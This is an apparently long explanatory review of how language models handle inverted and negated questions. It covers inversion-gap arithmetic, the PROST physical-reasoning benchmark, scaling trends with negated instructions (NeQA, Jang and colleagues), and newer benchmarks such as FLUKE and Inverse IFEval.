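The model's overall accuracy limits how large the gap can be. Let m be the mean of the two accuracies and g the size of the gap, both written as fractions. The higher accuracy is m + g/2, which can't exceed 1, so g can't exceed 2 − 2m. The lower accuracy is m − g/2, which can't be less than 0, so g can't exceed 2m either. The largest possible gap is therefore the smaller of 2m and 2 − 2m.

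The largest possible gap is 100 points when the mean accuracy is 50%, 60 points at 70%, 20 points at 90%, and 4 points at 98%. Real results can come very close to this limit. On PROST's questions about breaking, a small version of RoBERTa averaged 45.0%, which allows a gap of up to 90 points, and its gap was 89.6.

Because of this limit, gaps shrink as models approach 100% accuracy, whatever the reason for the improvement. Suppose an older model scores 80% on the originals and 60% on the inverses, and its successor scores 96% and 92%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 4. But the error rates are 20% and 40% for the older model and 4% and 8% for the newer one, so inverting the question doubles the error rate for both. The gap is also one third of its limit in both cases.

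Neither figure should replace the gap. The newer model makes far fewer mistakes on inverses, and its users will care more about that than about a ratio. Ratios are also unstable when errors are rare. In a test of 100 pairs, the difference between 4 errors and 8 could easily be luck. If a model scores close to 100% on both versions, a gap is easier to see with harder questions.

### Two different models with the same gap

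A simple calculation, which real models won't follow exactly, shows why the gap should be reported with an accuracy figure. Suppose every question has two options, and a model answers an original question correctly with probability q. Given the inverse, it detects the change with probability s and switches to the other option. Otherwise it repeats its original answer.

If the model notices the change, it gets the inverse right whenever it would have got the original right, which has probability q. If it doesn't notice, it gets the inverse right only when it would have got the original wrong, which has probability 1 − q. Its accuracy on inverses is therefore sq + (1 − s)(1 − q). Subtracting this from q gives the gap:

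gap = (1 − s)(2q − 1)

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) use the same formula in *Beyond Positive Scaling* to explain how accuracy on negated questions changes with model size. They don't claim that the formula predicts exact scores.

The table gives the formula's results for two imaginary models.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on originals (q) | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of noticing the inversion (s) | 0% | 78% |
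| Accuracy on inverses | 40% | about 75% |
| Inversion gap | 20 points | about 20 points |
| Pair accuracy | 0% | about 74% |
| Discordant pairs | 100% | 22% |

Models C and D have almost the same small gap for different reasons. Model C always answers the inverted question as if it were the original, but its gap is small because its answers are little better than guesses. Model D handles the inversion correctly most of the time, but it answers nearly all the original questions correctly, so it usually loses a point when it misses an inversion. The accuracies distinguish the two models, and pair accuracy does so even more clearly.

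Under this formula, if a model never notices inversions (s = 0), its gap widens as it learns more facts. The gap is 4 points for such a model with 52% accuracy on the originals, 20 points at 60% and 90 points at 95%. A growing gap can therefore mean that a model has learned more facts without getting better at reading questions.

In principle, a tester could rearrange the formula to estimate how often a model accounts for the inversion, as s = 1 − gap ÷ (2q − 1). This doesn't work near chance, because at 52% accuracy the gap can't exceed 4 points, while random error could be about ±10 points even with 400 pairs. For models with higher accuracy, counting discordant pairs is simpler, since under these assumptions their share equals 1 − s.

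But the assumptions are doubtful in at least three ways:

- Real models have habits besides repeating the original answer. Whenever q is above 50%, the formula gives a positive gap unless the model notices every inversion, so it can't produce Model A's mix of no gap and 40 discordant pairs. A preference for the first option can.
- Noticing may depend on what the model knows. The formula gives every question the same chance, but the link that Yoon and colleagues found between confidence and repeated answers suggests otherwise. Their measure also covers only the questions that a model first answered correctly, which was 52% of them for GPT-5.6 Luna and 54% for Claude Sonnet 5.
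- A model may register an inversion without changing its answer. In *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026), six models scored at least 88.7% on positive prompts and well below that on negated ones. Yet their sensitivity to the negation, calculated from the scores they gave to possible answers, was above 95%. The negation seems to have affected nearly every answer, often by too little to change which one came out on top. In the formula, s would count all those cases as failures to notice.

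### Reading a gap together with accuracy

There seems to be no generally accepted threshold for a large gap, and because of the ceiling, a single threshold probably wouldn't suit every test. Statistical significance can't serve as the threshold. In the earlier example with 10,000 items, a difference of 0.1 points had a p-value of about 0.004, though hardly anyone would call it large.

The gap is more useful when read alongside both accuracies. The table shows how to do this for two-option questions, assuming the question pairs are sound and there are enough of them to rule out luck.

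| Originals | Inverses | Gap | What it suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 1 | The model follows the direction on most of these questions; at most 11 pairs in 100 are discordant | Whether a gap appears on harder questions |
| 95% | 75% | 20 | The model usually follows the direction but does clearly worse on inverses | Whether people also find the inverses harder, and whether a plain rewording costs as much |
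| 80% | 80% | 0 | The model may be consistent, or it may contradict itself in up to 40% of pairs | Pair accuracy |
| 60% | 40% | 20 | The accuracies add up to 100%, as they would if the model ignored the direction | Whether pair accuracy is close to zero |
| 51% | 50% | 1 | The model is close to guessing, so the gap says almost nothing about how it reads | Easier questions, or a passage that supplies the facts |
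| 65% | 85% | −20 | Something favors the answers to the inverses | Option order, familiar names and answer bias |

With four options, a model that scores 26% on both versions belongs in the row for guessing. Accuracies that add up to less than 100% are also harder to interpret, because different problems can produce them. A model that ignores the direction and often picks a city from the middle of the ranking will be wrong on both questions, just like a model that reads carefully but doesn't know the map.

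## The PROST experiment on physical reasoning

PROST is a benchmark of 18,736 multiple-choice questions about how everyday objects behave, such as which of four things will break if someone drops them. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder published it in August 2021. People learn about weight and balance by handling things, and the researchers suspected that models trained only on text would reason badly about physical events. Inverted questions were one of their main tests. A model's accuracy differed by an average of 17.6 percentage points between the original and inverted questions. That figure is hard to interpret, because most of the models scored close to chance and most of the inverted questions listed different objects from the originals.

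### How the questions work

The questions cover ten concepts. One is direction, such as which way a person faces after turning left. Three are attributes that can be ranked: mass, height and circumference. The other six are affordances, meaning ways an object or surface can behave or be used: stacking, rolling, grasping, breaking, sliding and bouncing.

The researchers wrote 14 templates by hand, so that the same sentences were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and filled them in with CheckList. Each question has a short scene followed by a sentence with a blank, and the model chooses one of four words to fill it. Here are two of the templates.

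| | Attribute template (circumference) | Affordance template (breaking) |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | "A person paints a circle around" four objects | "A person drops" four objects "from a balcony" |
| Sentence to complete | "The circle around the [blank] takes the [most/least] amount of paint" | "The [blank] is the [most/least] likely to break" |
| Objects | Book, microwave, table, car, house, mountain | Breakable: bottle, egg, glass, mirror, plate. Sturdy: ball, coin, pen, pillow, shirt |

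Each attribute has six objects with a clear order. There are 15 ways to choose four of them and 24 ways to arrange each four, which makes 360 lists. With two superlatives, each attribute template produces 720 questions. Each affordance has five objects with the property and five without it. A list contains one object from one group and three from the other, so there are 50 combinations for each wording. With 24 arrangements and two wordings, each affordance template produces 2,400 questions. Together, the six attribute templates, the six affordance templates and 16 questions about direction make 18,736 questions.

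PROST has no training questions. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues provided none because a model trained on questions from the same source as the test can learn patterns that the two sets share, and then score well without any physical reasoning.

Nine people checked the objects. They agreed completely on the rankings by mass, height and circumference, and their agreement on which objects belonged in each affordance group was 94.6%. The researchers describe PROST as trivial for people but report no human scores on the questions themselves, so it is unknown whether people find "least likely to break" any harder than "most likely to break".

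### Same objects or different objects

Inverting an attribute question changes only the direction word and keeps the same four objects, so the two questions form a matched pair. As with the questions about cities, a model that ignores the direction word can't average more than 50% over the two wordings. For example, the mountain appears in 10 of the 15 combinations for circumference, so a model that picks the mountain whenever it can will get at least two thirds of the "most" questions right and at least two thirds of the "least" questions wrong.

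Affordance questions, which make up more than three quarters of PROST, are not matched in this way. The original might list a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen, while the inverse might list a coin, a glass, a mirror and an egg, so that each has a single right answer.

One consequence of changing the objects is that the 50% limit no longer applies. The right answer to an affordance question is always either the only breakable object among sturdy ones or the only sturdy object among breakable ones. A model that could sort the objects by breakability and pick the exception would get both versions right without using the word "most" or "least".

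Second, a single mistaken fact can produce a gap. Suppose a model follows every superlative correctly and is right about nine of the ten objects, but treats a bottle as sturdy, which a plastic one would be.

- On the "most likely" questions, the bottle is the right answer a fifth of the time. The model then sees four objects that all seem sturdy and has to guess, so it scores 85% overall.
- On the "least likely" questions, the bottle is one of the three breakable objects 60% of the time. The model then has to guess between two objects that seem sturdy, so it scores 70% overall.

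The gap is 15 points, not far below the average in the study, although this model never misreads a question.

### Overall accuracy

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tested 17 general-purpose models from the GPT, GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and T5 families. The largest, T5-3B, had 2.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They also tested four sizes of UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained further on eight question-answering datasets.

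The question format varied by model. For the GPT models, the researchers put each of the four words in the blank and took the sentence with the highest probability under the model as its answer. The other general-purpose models predicted the missing word from the four options. UnifiedQA received an ordinary question with lettered answers. Its scores may be higher partly because this format suited its training.

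Random guessing would score 25%. Among the general-purpose models with results for all ten concepts, the best was ALBERT-XL at 31.8% and the worst was the smallest GPT-2 at 23.6%. T5-3B reached 33.3%, but its average leaves out sliding because the researchers wanted every answer to be a single vocabulary piece, and T5 splits "ice" and "frost". UnifiedQA-3B scored highest of all the models, at 46.7% on the same nine concepts. Every model scored below chance on at least one concept.

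The general-purpose models did best on direction (about 46%) and next best on mass (36.5%). Neither result is strong evidence of physical knowledge. The direction score comes from 16 questions but counts for a tenth of the overall average, so one more correct answer about a bouncing ball can raise a model's average by more than a point.

Guessing is a simpler explanation for the mass result than knowledge of what things weigh. One of the two mass templates puts two objects on a seesaw and asks which side moves up or down, but offers four objects as answers. A model that picks at random between the two objects in the scene will be right half the time. If it also guesses among all four answers on the other template, it will average 37.5%, slightly more than the models scored.

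### Accuracy on each wording

The 17.6-point average covers the 17 general-purpose models. T5-small had the smallest average gap, at 5.5 points, and GPT-2 XL had the largest, at 30.6. GPT-2 XL's gaps varied by concept, from 1.5 points on circumference to 56.1 on stacking.

The published figures include the mean accuracy and the absolute gap, but not the accuracy on each wording. For a concept with one template, adding half the gap to the mean gives the higher accuracy, and subtracting half gives the lower one. This doesn't work for mass, height or circumference, because each of those figures combines two templates, and a model may have done better on "most" in one and on "least" in the other.

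| Model and concept | Mean accuracy | Gap | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, breaking | 45.0% | 89.6 | about 89.8% | about 0.2% |
| T5-small, stacking | 25.0% | 0.0 | about 25.0% | about 25.0% |
| UnifiedQA-3B, breaking | 81.4% | 13.4 | about 88.1% | about 74.7% |
| UnifiedQA-3B, bouncing | 24.8% | 26.4 | about 38.0% | about 11.6% |

RoBERTa-base got nearly every question about breaking right in one wording and nearly every question wrong in the other. It probably named a breakable object both times, because "glass" and "break" often appear together in text, whichever superlative comes between them. Naming a breakable object is right when only one object can break and always wrong when three can. But the gap between the two scores is given without a sign, so we can only guess which wording was easier. A model that always named a sturdy object would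 produce the same gap, with the scores for the two wordings swapped.

The larger RoBERTa model had a much smaller gap on breaking, 31.5 points, mainly because it did far worse than the smaller model on the easier wording and little better on the harder one. Its mean accuracy was only 23.8%, which works out at about 40% on the easier wording and 8% on the harder one.

T5-small did no better than guessing on stacking, so its gap of zero isn't a sign of understanding either. Its numbers are also suspiciously neat, since random guesses on 1,200 questions of each kind would typically leave a gap of a point or two. A model that always chose the object in the same position would score exactly 25% on both wordings, because the right answer appears equally often in all four positions. T5-base also had a mean of 25.0% and a gap of 0.0 on stacking.

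UnifiedQA-3B had clearly learned a good deal about what breaks, but it made about twice as many errors on one wording as on the other (25% against 12%), perhaps because it sometimes missed the superlative. However, its two scores are also close to the 85% and 70% of the imaginary model that was wrong only about bottles. Answers to the individual questions would help to separate the two explanations by showing whether the errors clustered around one or two objects. On bouncing, UnifiedQA-3B was at chance overall and far below it on one wording, so whatever it had learned about breaking did not carry over.

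Better evidence that UnifiedQA-3B followed the direction of some questions comes from concepts where its gaps were largest. Its mean accuracy was 66.9% on circumference and 55.2% on height. Those questions are matched pairs, so a model that ignored the direction word could not have averaged more than 50%. On circumference, UnifiedQA-3B must have answered both questions correctly in at least a third of the pairs. But its gaps were 36.1 points on circumference and 46.2 on height, so it was far from reliable. None of the 17 general-purpose models averaged more than 50% on any attribute, so their scores are compatible with ignoring the direction word completely.

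### The order of the objects

The position of the right answer in the scene affected accuracy more than the wording did. Averaged over the model families, accuracy was 35.7% when the right object came first, 25.0% when it came second, 9.0% third and 40.0% last. T5 had the widest spread, with 52.4% for the first position and 1.9% for the third. UnifiedQA also tended to choose objects at the ends of the list, though its accuracy for the third position was higher than T5's, at 18.8%.

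Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues argue that the order in which the objects are listed would not affect a reader who understood the questions. This seems right, because reordering the names of objects that fall from a balcony doesn't change which of them breaks.

Because PROST includes every order of the answer options, a preference for one position affects both wordings equally and can't by itself cause an inversion gap. It can hide a gap, though, by pulling both accuracies towards 25%. This may partly explain T5-small's low average gap, so the low gap is not good evidence that T5-small handles the two wordings more consistently than the other models.

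### Would larger models do better?

The researchers concluded that larger models and more text would probably bring only marginal gains. T5-3B has 47 times as many parameters as T5-small, but scored only 6.3 points higher and did worse on bouncing. ALBERT-XL beat the larger ALBERT-XXL, and GPT-2 Medium beat GPT-2 Large. The average gap also grew with size in some families, from 16.7 points for the smallest GPT-2 to 30.6 for the largest, and from 5.5 to 14.0 in T5.

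Their results for UnifiedQA don't fit this conclusion as well. Its accuracy rose from 26.6% for the small version to 46.7% for the 3B version. The researchers emphasize that 46.7% is still poor, given how much relevant text UnifiedQA had trained on. But the comparison with T5 suggests that size helps more once a model has learned to answer questions.

Later tests of larger models at first supported the prediction. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) ran PROST on their own 20-billion-parameter model and several others. BigScience, an international research collaboration, published scores for its BLOOM model and Meta's OPT in 2022, though it labeled them intermediate. The table compares these models with GPT-2 XL and the more recent Llama 3.

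| Model | Year of result | Parameters | PROST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2021 | 1.6 billion | 30.1% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 2022 | about 7 billion | 28.8% |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 2022 | about 175 billion | 26.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 20 billion | 29.6% |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | 29.8% |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 billion | 29.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 36% |

The 2021 averages count each concept equally, while the later ones appear to count each question equally, which would lower GPT-2 XL's score to about 28%. Even so, OPT scored only about two points higher with more than 100 times as many parameters.

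Larger models were still improving on other tests. Black and colleagues also tested a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 76.9% on PIQA, a two-option benchmark about everyday physical tasks, but only from 21.5% to 25.2% on PROST, which is still chance. PROST may test something that models don't learn from ordinary text, as its designers believed, or its unusual fill-in-the-blank sentences may have prevented models from using what they had learned.

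The result for Llama 3 favors the second explanation, at least in part. *TEXT2AFFORD* (Adak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested a version trained to follow instructions, which scored 36%, higher than models 20 times its size. The paper also tested two sizes of FLAN-T5, a version of T5 also trained on instructions. The larger scored 34% and the smaller 13%. A score of 13% is so far below chance that something systematic, perhaps the answer format, must have been wrong.

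More recently, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, gave models 46 tasks, including a group on physical reasoning, using pairs of inputs in which a small change reverses the correct answer. Six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters averaged 81% on the physical reasoning tasks, while GPT-2 did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. This evidence is indirect because the 81% is not a PROST score, but it makes it hard to believe that training on more text can bring only marginal gains in physical reasoning.

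No PROST scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026. The prediction about total accuracy held for the larger models of 2022 but now looks doubtful. The prediction that scale would not fix the difficulty with inverted questions remains untested on PROST, because none of these later studies reports an inversion gap. Llama 3's mean accuracy of 36% doesn't settle it, since the gap could be anything from 0 to 72 points.

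The study also doesn't test whether understanding requires experience of the world, though Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues took their results as support for that view. All their models learned from text alone, so no comparison could show whether experience would have helped. A model trained on images or in a simulated world might do better on PROST, or it might have the same trouble with unfamiliar sentences.

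A high score would not show that a model can reason about objects either. The researchers expected that a model without this ability could do well after training on part of PROST or on similar sentences. Adak and colleagues later trained Llama 3 on their own dataset, which records whether people can grasp, throw or otherwise use an object in a given sentence. The model's PROST score rose from 36% to 42%, with gains on five of the six affordances. The extra training may have taught the model useful facts about objects, but the total score doesn't show whether it got better at telling "most" from "least".

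## Negated instructions and the effect of model size

PROST inverts the question itself, but a tester can also invert the accompanying instruction, for example by asking for the incorrect answer. In experiments from 2022, larger models did better with the original instructions and worse with the inverted ones. Later work found that this trend depends on a model's training and on whether it reasons before answering, and that a model can detect a negation and still answer as if it weren't there.

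### Good scores with irrelevant instructions

A model can do a task well without using the instruction that describes it. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) asked models to judge whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. They wrote more than 30 templates for the task. Some contained a proper instruction, such as "Can we infer that" followed by the second sentence. Some contained a misleading instruction, to judge whether the second sentence was a paraphrase or whether the text was sports news. Others contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes instead of an instruction.

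The models ranged from 235 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and they saw between 4 and 256 solved examples. Irrelevant remarks worked about as well as proper instructions for every model. Each model did significantly worse with at least one kind of misleading instruction, but which kind varied. Accuracy was usually far lower with no extra text at all, so even irrelevant text helped.

Solved examples reveal the task, so a person who had seen 32 of them might ignore an odd instruction too. Results without examples are therefore more informative. Most of the models barely beat guessing without examples. T0, which its developers had trained on hundreds of written instructions, was the exception, but its 3-billion-parameter version did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. Only T0++, a version trained on more datasets, clearly distinguished all the kinds of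 instruction, and it still scored surprisingly well with the misleading ones.

Misleading instructions are close to an inverse test. In a sample of 30 sentence pairs, Webson and Pavlick found 17 in which the first sentence implied the second, but only one paraphrase. If a model asked whether the sentences were paraphrases actually answered that question, it would say No almost every time and be right about implication only about half the time. A much higher score means the model did the original task and ignored the instruction. An inverted instruction makes this easier to check because every item has a known new answer.

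### Asking for the incorrect answer

In *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Prompts?*, Jang, Ye and Seo (2022) inverted the instructions for nine datasets. Three test everyday reasoning and simple science (PIQA, ARC-Easy and COPA), three involve completing a text (HellaSwag, StoryCloze and Lambada), and three contain factual questions (WebQuestions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA). The researchers rewrote each instruction by hand, changing "correct" to "incorrect", "appropriate" to "inappropriate" or "natural" to "unnatural". They took 300 items from each dataset and used each item with both the original and the inverted instruction.

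The tests covered four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and Meta's OPT models, which start at 125 million. On all nine datasets, larger models tended to score higher with the original instruction and lower with the negated one. The average of the two scores stayed at about 50%.

A model that ignored the word "incorrect" would get that 50% average, because each of its answers would be right under exactly one of the two instructions. This holds even for questions with four options, because Jang and colleagues accepted any of the three wrong options under the negated instruction. Random guessing would also average 50%, but the original scores would not then rise with model size. The larger models did worse on negated instructions because they knew more of the correct answers and gave them anyway.

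The researchers then tried several remedies:

- **Training on instructions.** InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, did slightly better than GPT-3 on the negated versions. Its larger sizes still did worse than its smaller ones, and the same was true of T0.
- **Solved examples.** Adding examples to the prompt helped only in some cases. The clearest was the largest GPT-3 on factual questions, where the average rose above 50%.
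- **Further training on the task.** Small OPT models learned to handle negated instructions after training on up to 10,000 items per dataset, but they got worse at the original instructions. The average stayed at about 50%.

The trade-off in the last result may have arisen because every instruction in the training data was negated. A model could learn to always choose the wrong answer without using the instruction. Tafjord and colleagues avoided this with BERT by mixing original and flipped questions.

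Jang and colleagues also tested three 13-year-olds on one dataset of each type, with 50 original and 50 negated items from each. The best method for the models averaged 31.3 points below the teenagers across the original and negated items. Three teenagers are a small sample, and the average doesn't show whether they found the negated items harder. But such a large difference makes it unlikely that the instructions were too confusing to follow.

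The researchers suggested that the trend arises because instructions to give a wrong answer are rare in training text. A larger model is better at predicting ordinary text, so it more strongly favors the natural ending of a story, and one unusual word in the instruction may not be enough to override this. They thought rebalancing the training text would be impractical.

### When larger models did worse, then better

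Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 that the trend could reverse. Their dataset, NeQA, has 1,718 negated questions with two options each. They adapted 1,218 from an existing collection of negated facts. The other 500 are science questions that they negated using one of six rules, such as changing "is" to "isn't" or "able" to "unable", or adding "choose the wrong answer". In one item, "Pushing on a pedal isn't an example of", the right answer is "speed" and the wrong one is "force".

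The researchers checked and edited the questions by hand, but some are still strange. One reads "Child does not want?" with the options "love" and "marriage", and "marriage" is the right answer. The main experiments used 100 questions, drawn from 944 whose original versions larger models answered better than smaller models did. This selection made any effect of negation easier to see, but it also means the results may not apply to other questions. With only 100 questions, a score could be off by about 10 points by chance.

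The results for GPT-3 depended on how the researchers presented the questions.

| What GPT-3 received | Smallest | Second | Third | Largest | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 54% | 54% | 36% | 33% | Falls |
| The question and a hint | 55% | 47% | 35% | 51% | Falls, then rises |
| Solved examples with written reasoning | 48% | 48% | 53% | 65% | Rises |

With the question alone, accuracy fell with size in three of the four model families. With written reasoning, the researchers classed accuracy as rising with size in all four, although Jurassic's went from 49% to 53% and then down to 51%, differences that could easily be luck.

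The prompt strongly affected the score of the largest of the first models in the GPT-3 Text Series, which had extra training on instructions and human preferences. It scored 31% with the question alone, 9% with solved examples that left out the reasoning, and 89% with examples that included it. At 9%, it was almost always choosing the answer to the original question. It could evidently answer most of these questions, but usually didn't when it had to answer at once. Two later versions of the same model scored 56% and 71% with the question alone. Their improvement may come from better training rather than size.

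#### How the two skills combine

To explain these curves, Zhang and colleagues split the task into two skills, answering the original question and understanding negation. They measured the second by testing whether a model could tell an original question from its negated version, where guessing would score 50%. As models grew, accuracy on the original questions rose fairly steadily, while accuracy at telling the two versions apart tended to stay near 50% and then rise sharply.

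The researchers combined the skills with the formula from the section on the accuracy gap, in which a model switches its answer only if it detects the negation. They set the chance of detection at zero for a model that tells the questions apart 50% of the time, and at one for a model that always does. The table shows this calculation for five invented models.

| Model, by size | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy at telling versions apart | Chance of noticing | Accuracy on negated questions |
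|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 50% | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| 4 | 80% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 90% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Model 3, for example, detects 10% of the negations and answers 70% of those questions correctly, for 7 points. It misses the other 90% and is right there only when its answer to the original question would have been wrong, which happens 30% of the time and adds 27 points. Its total of 34% is lower than model 1's score, even though model 3 is better at both skills.

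Performance would seem to get steadily worse with size in a family of models that stops at size 3, and steadily better in one that starts there. With stronger prompts and better training, the sharp rise appeared in smaller models, which would explain why the same questions produced all three trends.

Real scores match the general shape of the formula's predictions better than the exact values. The first of the two later versions answered 94% of the original questions correctly and distinguished original from negated questions 95% of the time. From these figures, the formula predicts a score of 85% on the negated questions, but the model scored 56%. For the second, the formula predicts 93%, but the model scored 71%. Both predictions were too high, and both models were much better at recognizing a negated question than at answering one.

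The researchers also tested whether rare negation in training could cause the fall. They trained several sizes of GPT-2 on film reviews, each followed by a sentence saying whether the review suggests the film is good or bad. When 0.01% of those sentences contained "not", larger models did worse on negated items. At 0.1%, accuracy fell and then rose with size, and at 1%, larger models did better. These results support Jang and colleagues' explanation but not their pessimism about fixing the problem, since one negated sentence in 100 was enough to reverse the fall. It is uncertain whether this carries over from short film reviews to the training of a large model.

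### Size and reasoning in newer models

Those results come from models released in 2023 or earlier. Hasan and colleagues note that Truong and colleagues also found, in the same period, that larger models were no better or worse with negation, and that only training on instructions eased the problem.

Size seems to help more in some newer model families. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on negated questions. The 4-billion-parameter model repeated its original answer in 61% of cases, the 12-billion model in 53% and the 27-billion model in 37%. Even 37% is high, given that the model had just answered the original versions of those questions correctly.

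Results on FLUKE, a set of edited test items by Otmakhova and colleagues, are less encouraging about the effect of model size. For most tasks, the main score is the percentage of pairs in which a model gets only the original or only the edited item right. To avoid this, a model that gets the original right must change its answer if the edit changes the correct answer, and keep it otherwise. On school arithmetic problems with an added negation, the score was 22% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 17% with 70 billion and 18% with 405 billion. With spelling mistakes instead, it was 10% for the smallest model and 2% for the other two.

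The same study included two models that reason before answering, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. On the arithmetic problems, negation produced discordant pairs in 7% of cases for GPT-5 and 9% for DeepSeek R1, compared with 15–18% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the largest Llama. Reasoning made no such difference on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a model follows instructions such as using exactly two bullet points. All five models scored 22–24% there. Telling GPT-5 what kind of edit the researchers had made did not consistently improve its results.

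These percentages are not inversion gaps. Each is based on about 100 items, some kinds of negation leave the correct answer unchanged, and the edited item may be harder than the original. But on the arithmetic problems, negation affected a noticeably larger share of pairs than any other kind of edit, none of which affected more than 4% on average.

Yoon and colleagues trained the 12-billion Gemma model on negated factual questions, using a method that requires a bigger change the more confident the model is in its original answer. On five other benchmarks, the trained model changed its answer in 85% of cases, up from 47%, while its accuracy on the original questions stayed at 37%. So a model can improve on negated questions without the loss that Jang and colleagues saw.

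Ordinary training on example answers produced a similar rise, to 87%, but the model had learned to rely on a few stock replies. When one of these replies was also the original answer, the model changed its answer only 19% of the time, down from 34% before training. The overall score does not show this, much as a good score did not show that the instructions were irrelevant in Webson and Pavlick's experiment.

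### Requests for deliberately wrong answers

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether language models follow instructions that conflict with how developers usually train them to respond. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026) presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese, and a language model marks the answers. One type asks for computer code without comments, and another asks for deliberate spelling mistakes. The type closest to an inverse question has 186 items and asks for deliberately incorrect answers.

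OpenAI's o3 scored highest overall, with 75.7% in English and 76.5% in Chinese. Models that reason before answering generally did better than those that don't. The table gives English scores for some of the models.

| Model | Reasons first | Overall | Deliberately wrong answers | Code without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | Yes | 75% | 94% | 86% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Yes | 65% | 33% | 85% |
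| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Yes | 54% | 58% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 49% | 57% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 50% | 31% | 83% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | No | 40% | 22% | 85% |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 30% | 14% | 76% |

When models were asked for deliberately wrong answers, reasoning mattered much more than size. The two Qwen3 models that reason scored within about a point of each other, although one is nearly eight times as large, and both scored far higher than the versions that don't reason. The gap was even wider in Chinese, where the reasoning versions scored 93–95% and the others 6–20%. GPT-OSS-120B is an exception, since it reasons before answering but still did badly on this type of question.

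The models that answer immediately had no trouble leaving comments out of code, so they can follow at least some instructions not to do what developers normally train them to do.

The low scores on deliberately giving wrong answers are harder to interpret because the task involves counting. A typical item lists ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five of them right. A model could understand the instruction, try to follow it and still get six right. Reasoning gives a model room to plan which questions to get wrong, so part of the advantage of reasoning may not come from understanding the instruction better. A simpler version would ask for one wrong answer to one question.

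### Misreading or trained habit?

Developers train chatbots to give correct answers, so a model may understand a request for a wrong answer and still give the right one out of habit. *Inverse IFEval* similarly attributes low scores to "cognitive inertia" from training on example answers. The benchmark can't establish the cause, because it doesn't compare models before and after that training.

Several tests could separate a misreading from a habit of answering correctly.

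| Test | Result if the model misreads | Result if the habit wins |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model what the instruction requires | It often gets this wrong | It explains the request correctly, then answers the original question |
| Use an inverse whose right answer is true, such as "which is lightest" | It still fails | It succeeds, because being correct and following the question no longer conflict |
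| Test a model before and after training on correct answers | The failure is there from the start | The failure appears or gets worse after training |

NeQA comes closest to the first test. A model that can tell a negated question from the original 95% of the time has not overlooked the negation, even if it answers only 56% of negated questions correctly. A habit of giving correct answers doesn't necessarily explain the errors either, because most NeQA questions don't ask for a wrong answer. For example, "speed" is a true answer to the question about the pedal.

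The same is true of the questions that Yoon and colleagues used. "Paris" is a true answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?" and "Madrid" is a false one, so a habit of answering truthfully would lead a model away from "Madrid", the mistake it makes.

Comparing models with different training also doesn't support the habit of giving correct answers as a general explanation. Jang and colleagues found the problem with negated instructions in GPT-3 and OPT, which had no special training to give users correct answers. InstructGPT, which had such training, did slightly better.

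This evidence better fits a different habit, a link between words that forms while a model learns to predict text. *How Language Models Process Negation* describes an experiment that blocked some later parts of six models from using earlier words in the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 points, to between 64% and 69%. The models had therefore processed some of the negations correctly before later steps overrode the result. The accuracy gains may be slightly overstated, because the paper reports the setting that worked best for each model. The paper also tested saved copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of its initial training. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early on and then partly recovered, so the link seems to form long before anyone trains a model to be helpful.

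Yoon and colleagues found that a negation can have too little effect as well as none. They measured how much attention one part of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model paid to the words that point to the original answer, such as "Spain". Inserting "not" cut that attention from 36% to 9% when the model went on to change its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its answer. Because the negation had an effect in both cases, it is hard to give a plain yes or no to whether the model understood the question.

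A trained habit of answering correctly remains a reasonable explanation for why models fail when asked to be deliberately wrong. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same two-option items to a model before and after its training on correct answers. Each item would have two inverted forms, one using the opposite word ("which is lighter?" for "which is heavier?") and one asking for the wrong option. The habit would be the likely cause if the earlier version did equally well on both forms, while the later version handled the opposite word but failed when asked for the wrong option.

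## Negated yes-or-no questions in recent models

Inverting a yes-or-no question reverses its correct answer, so a model that answers Yes to almost everything will get one of the two versions right, whatever the question is about. In July 2026, Hasan and colleagues published a benchmark that distinguishes this bias from difficulty with negation. Only nine of the 29 models they tested beat chance both when the correct answer was Yes and when it was No. Small changes in wording also mattered. The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78% to 21% when questions used "not correct" or "not valid" instead of "incorrect" or "invalid". Some of these errors probably come from the test, because a question with "not" can be read in two opposite ways and some of the expected answers are disputable.

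### The questions

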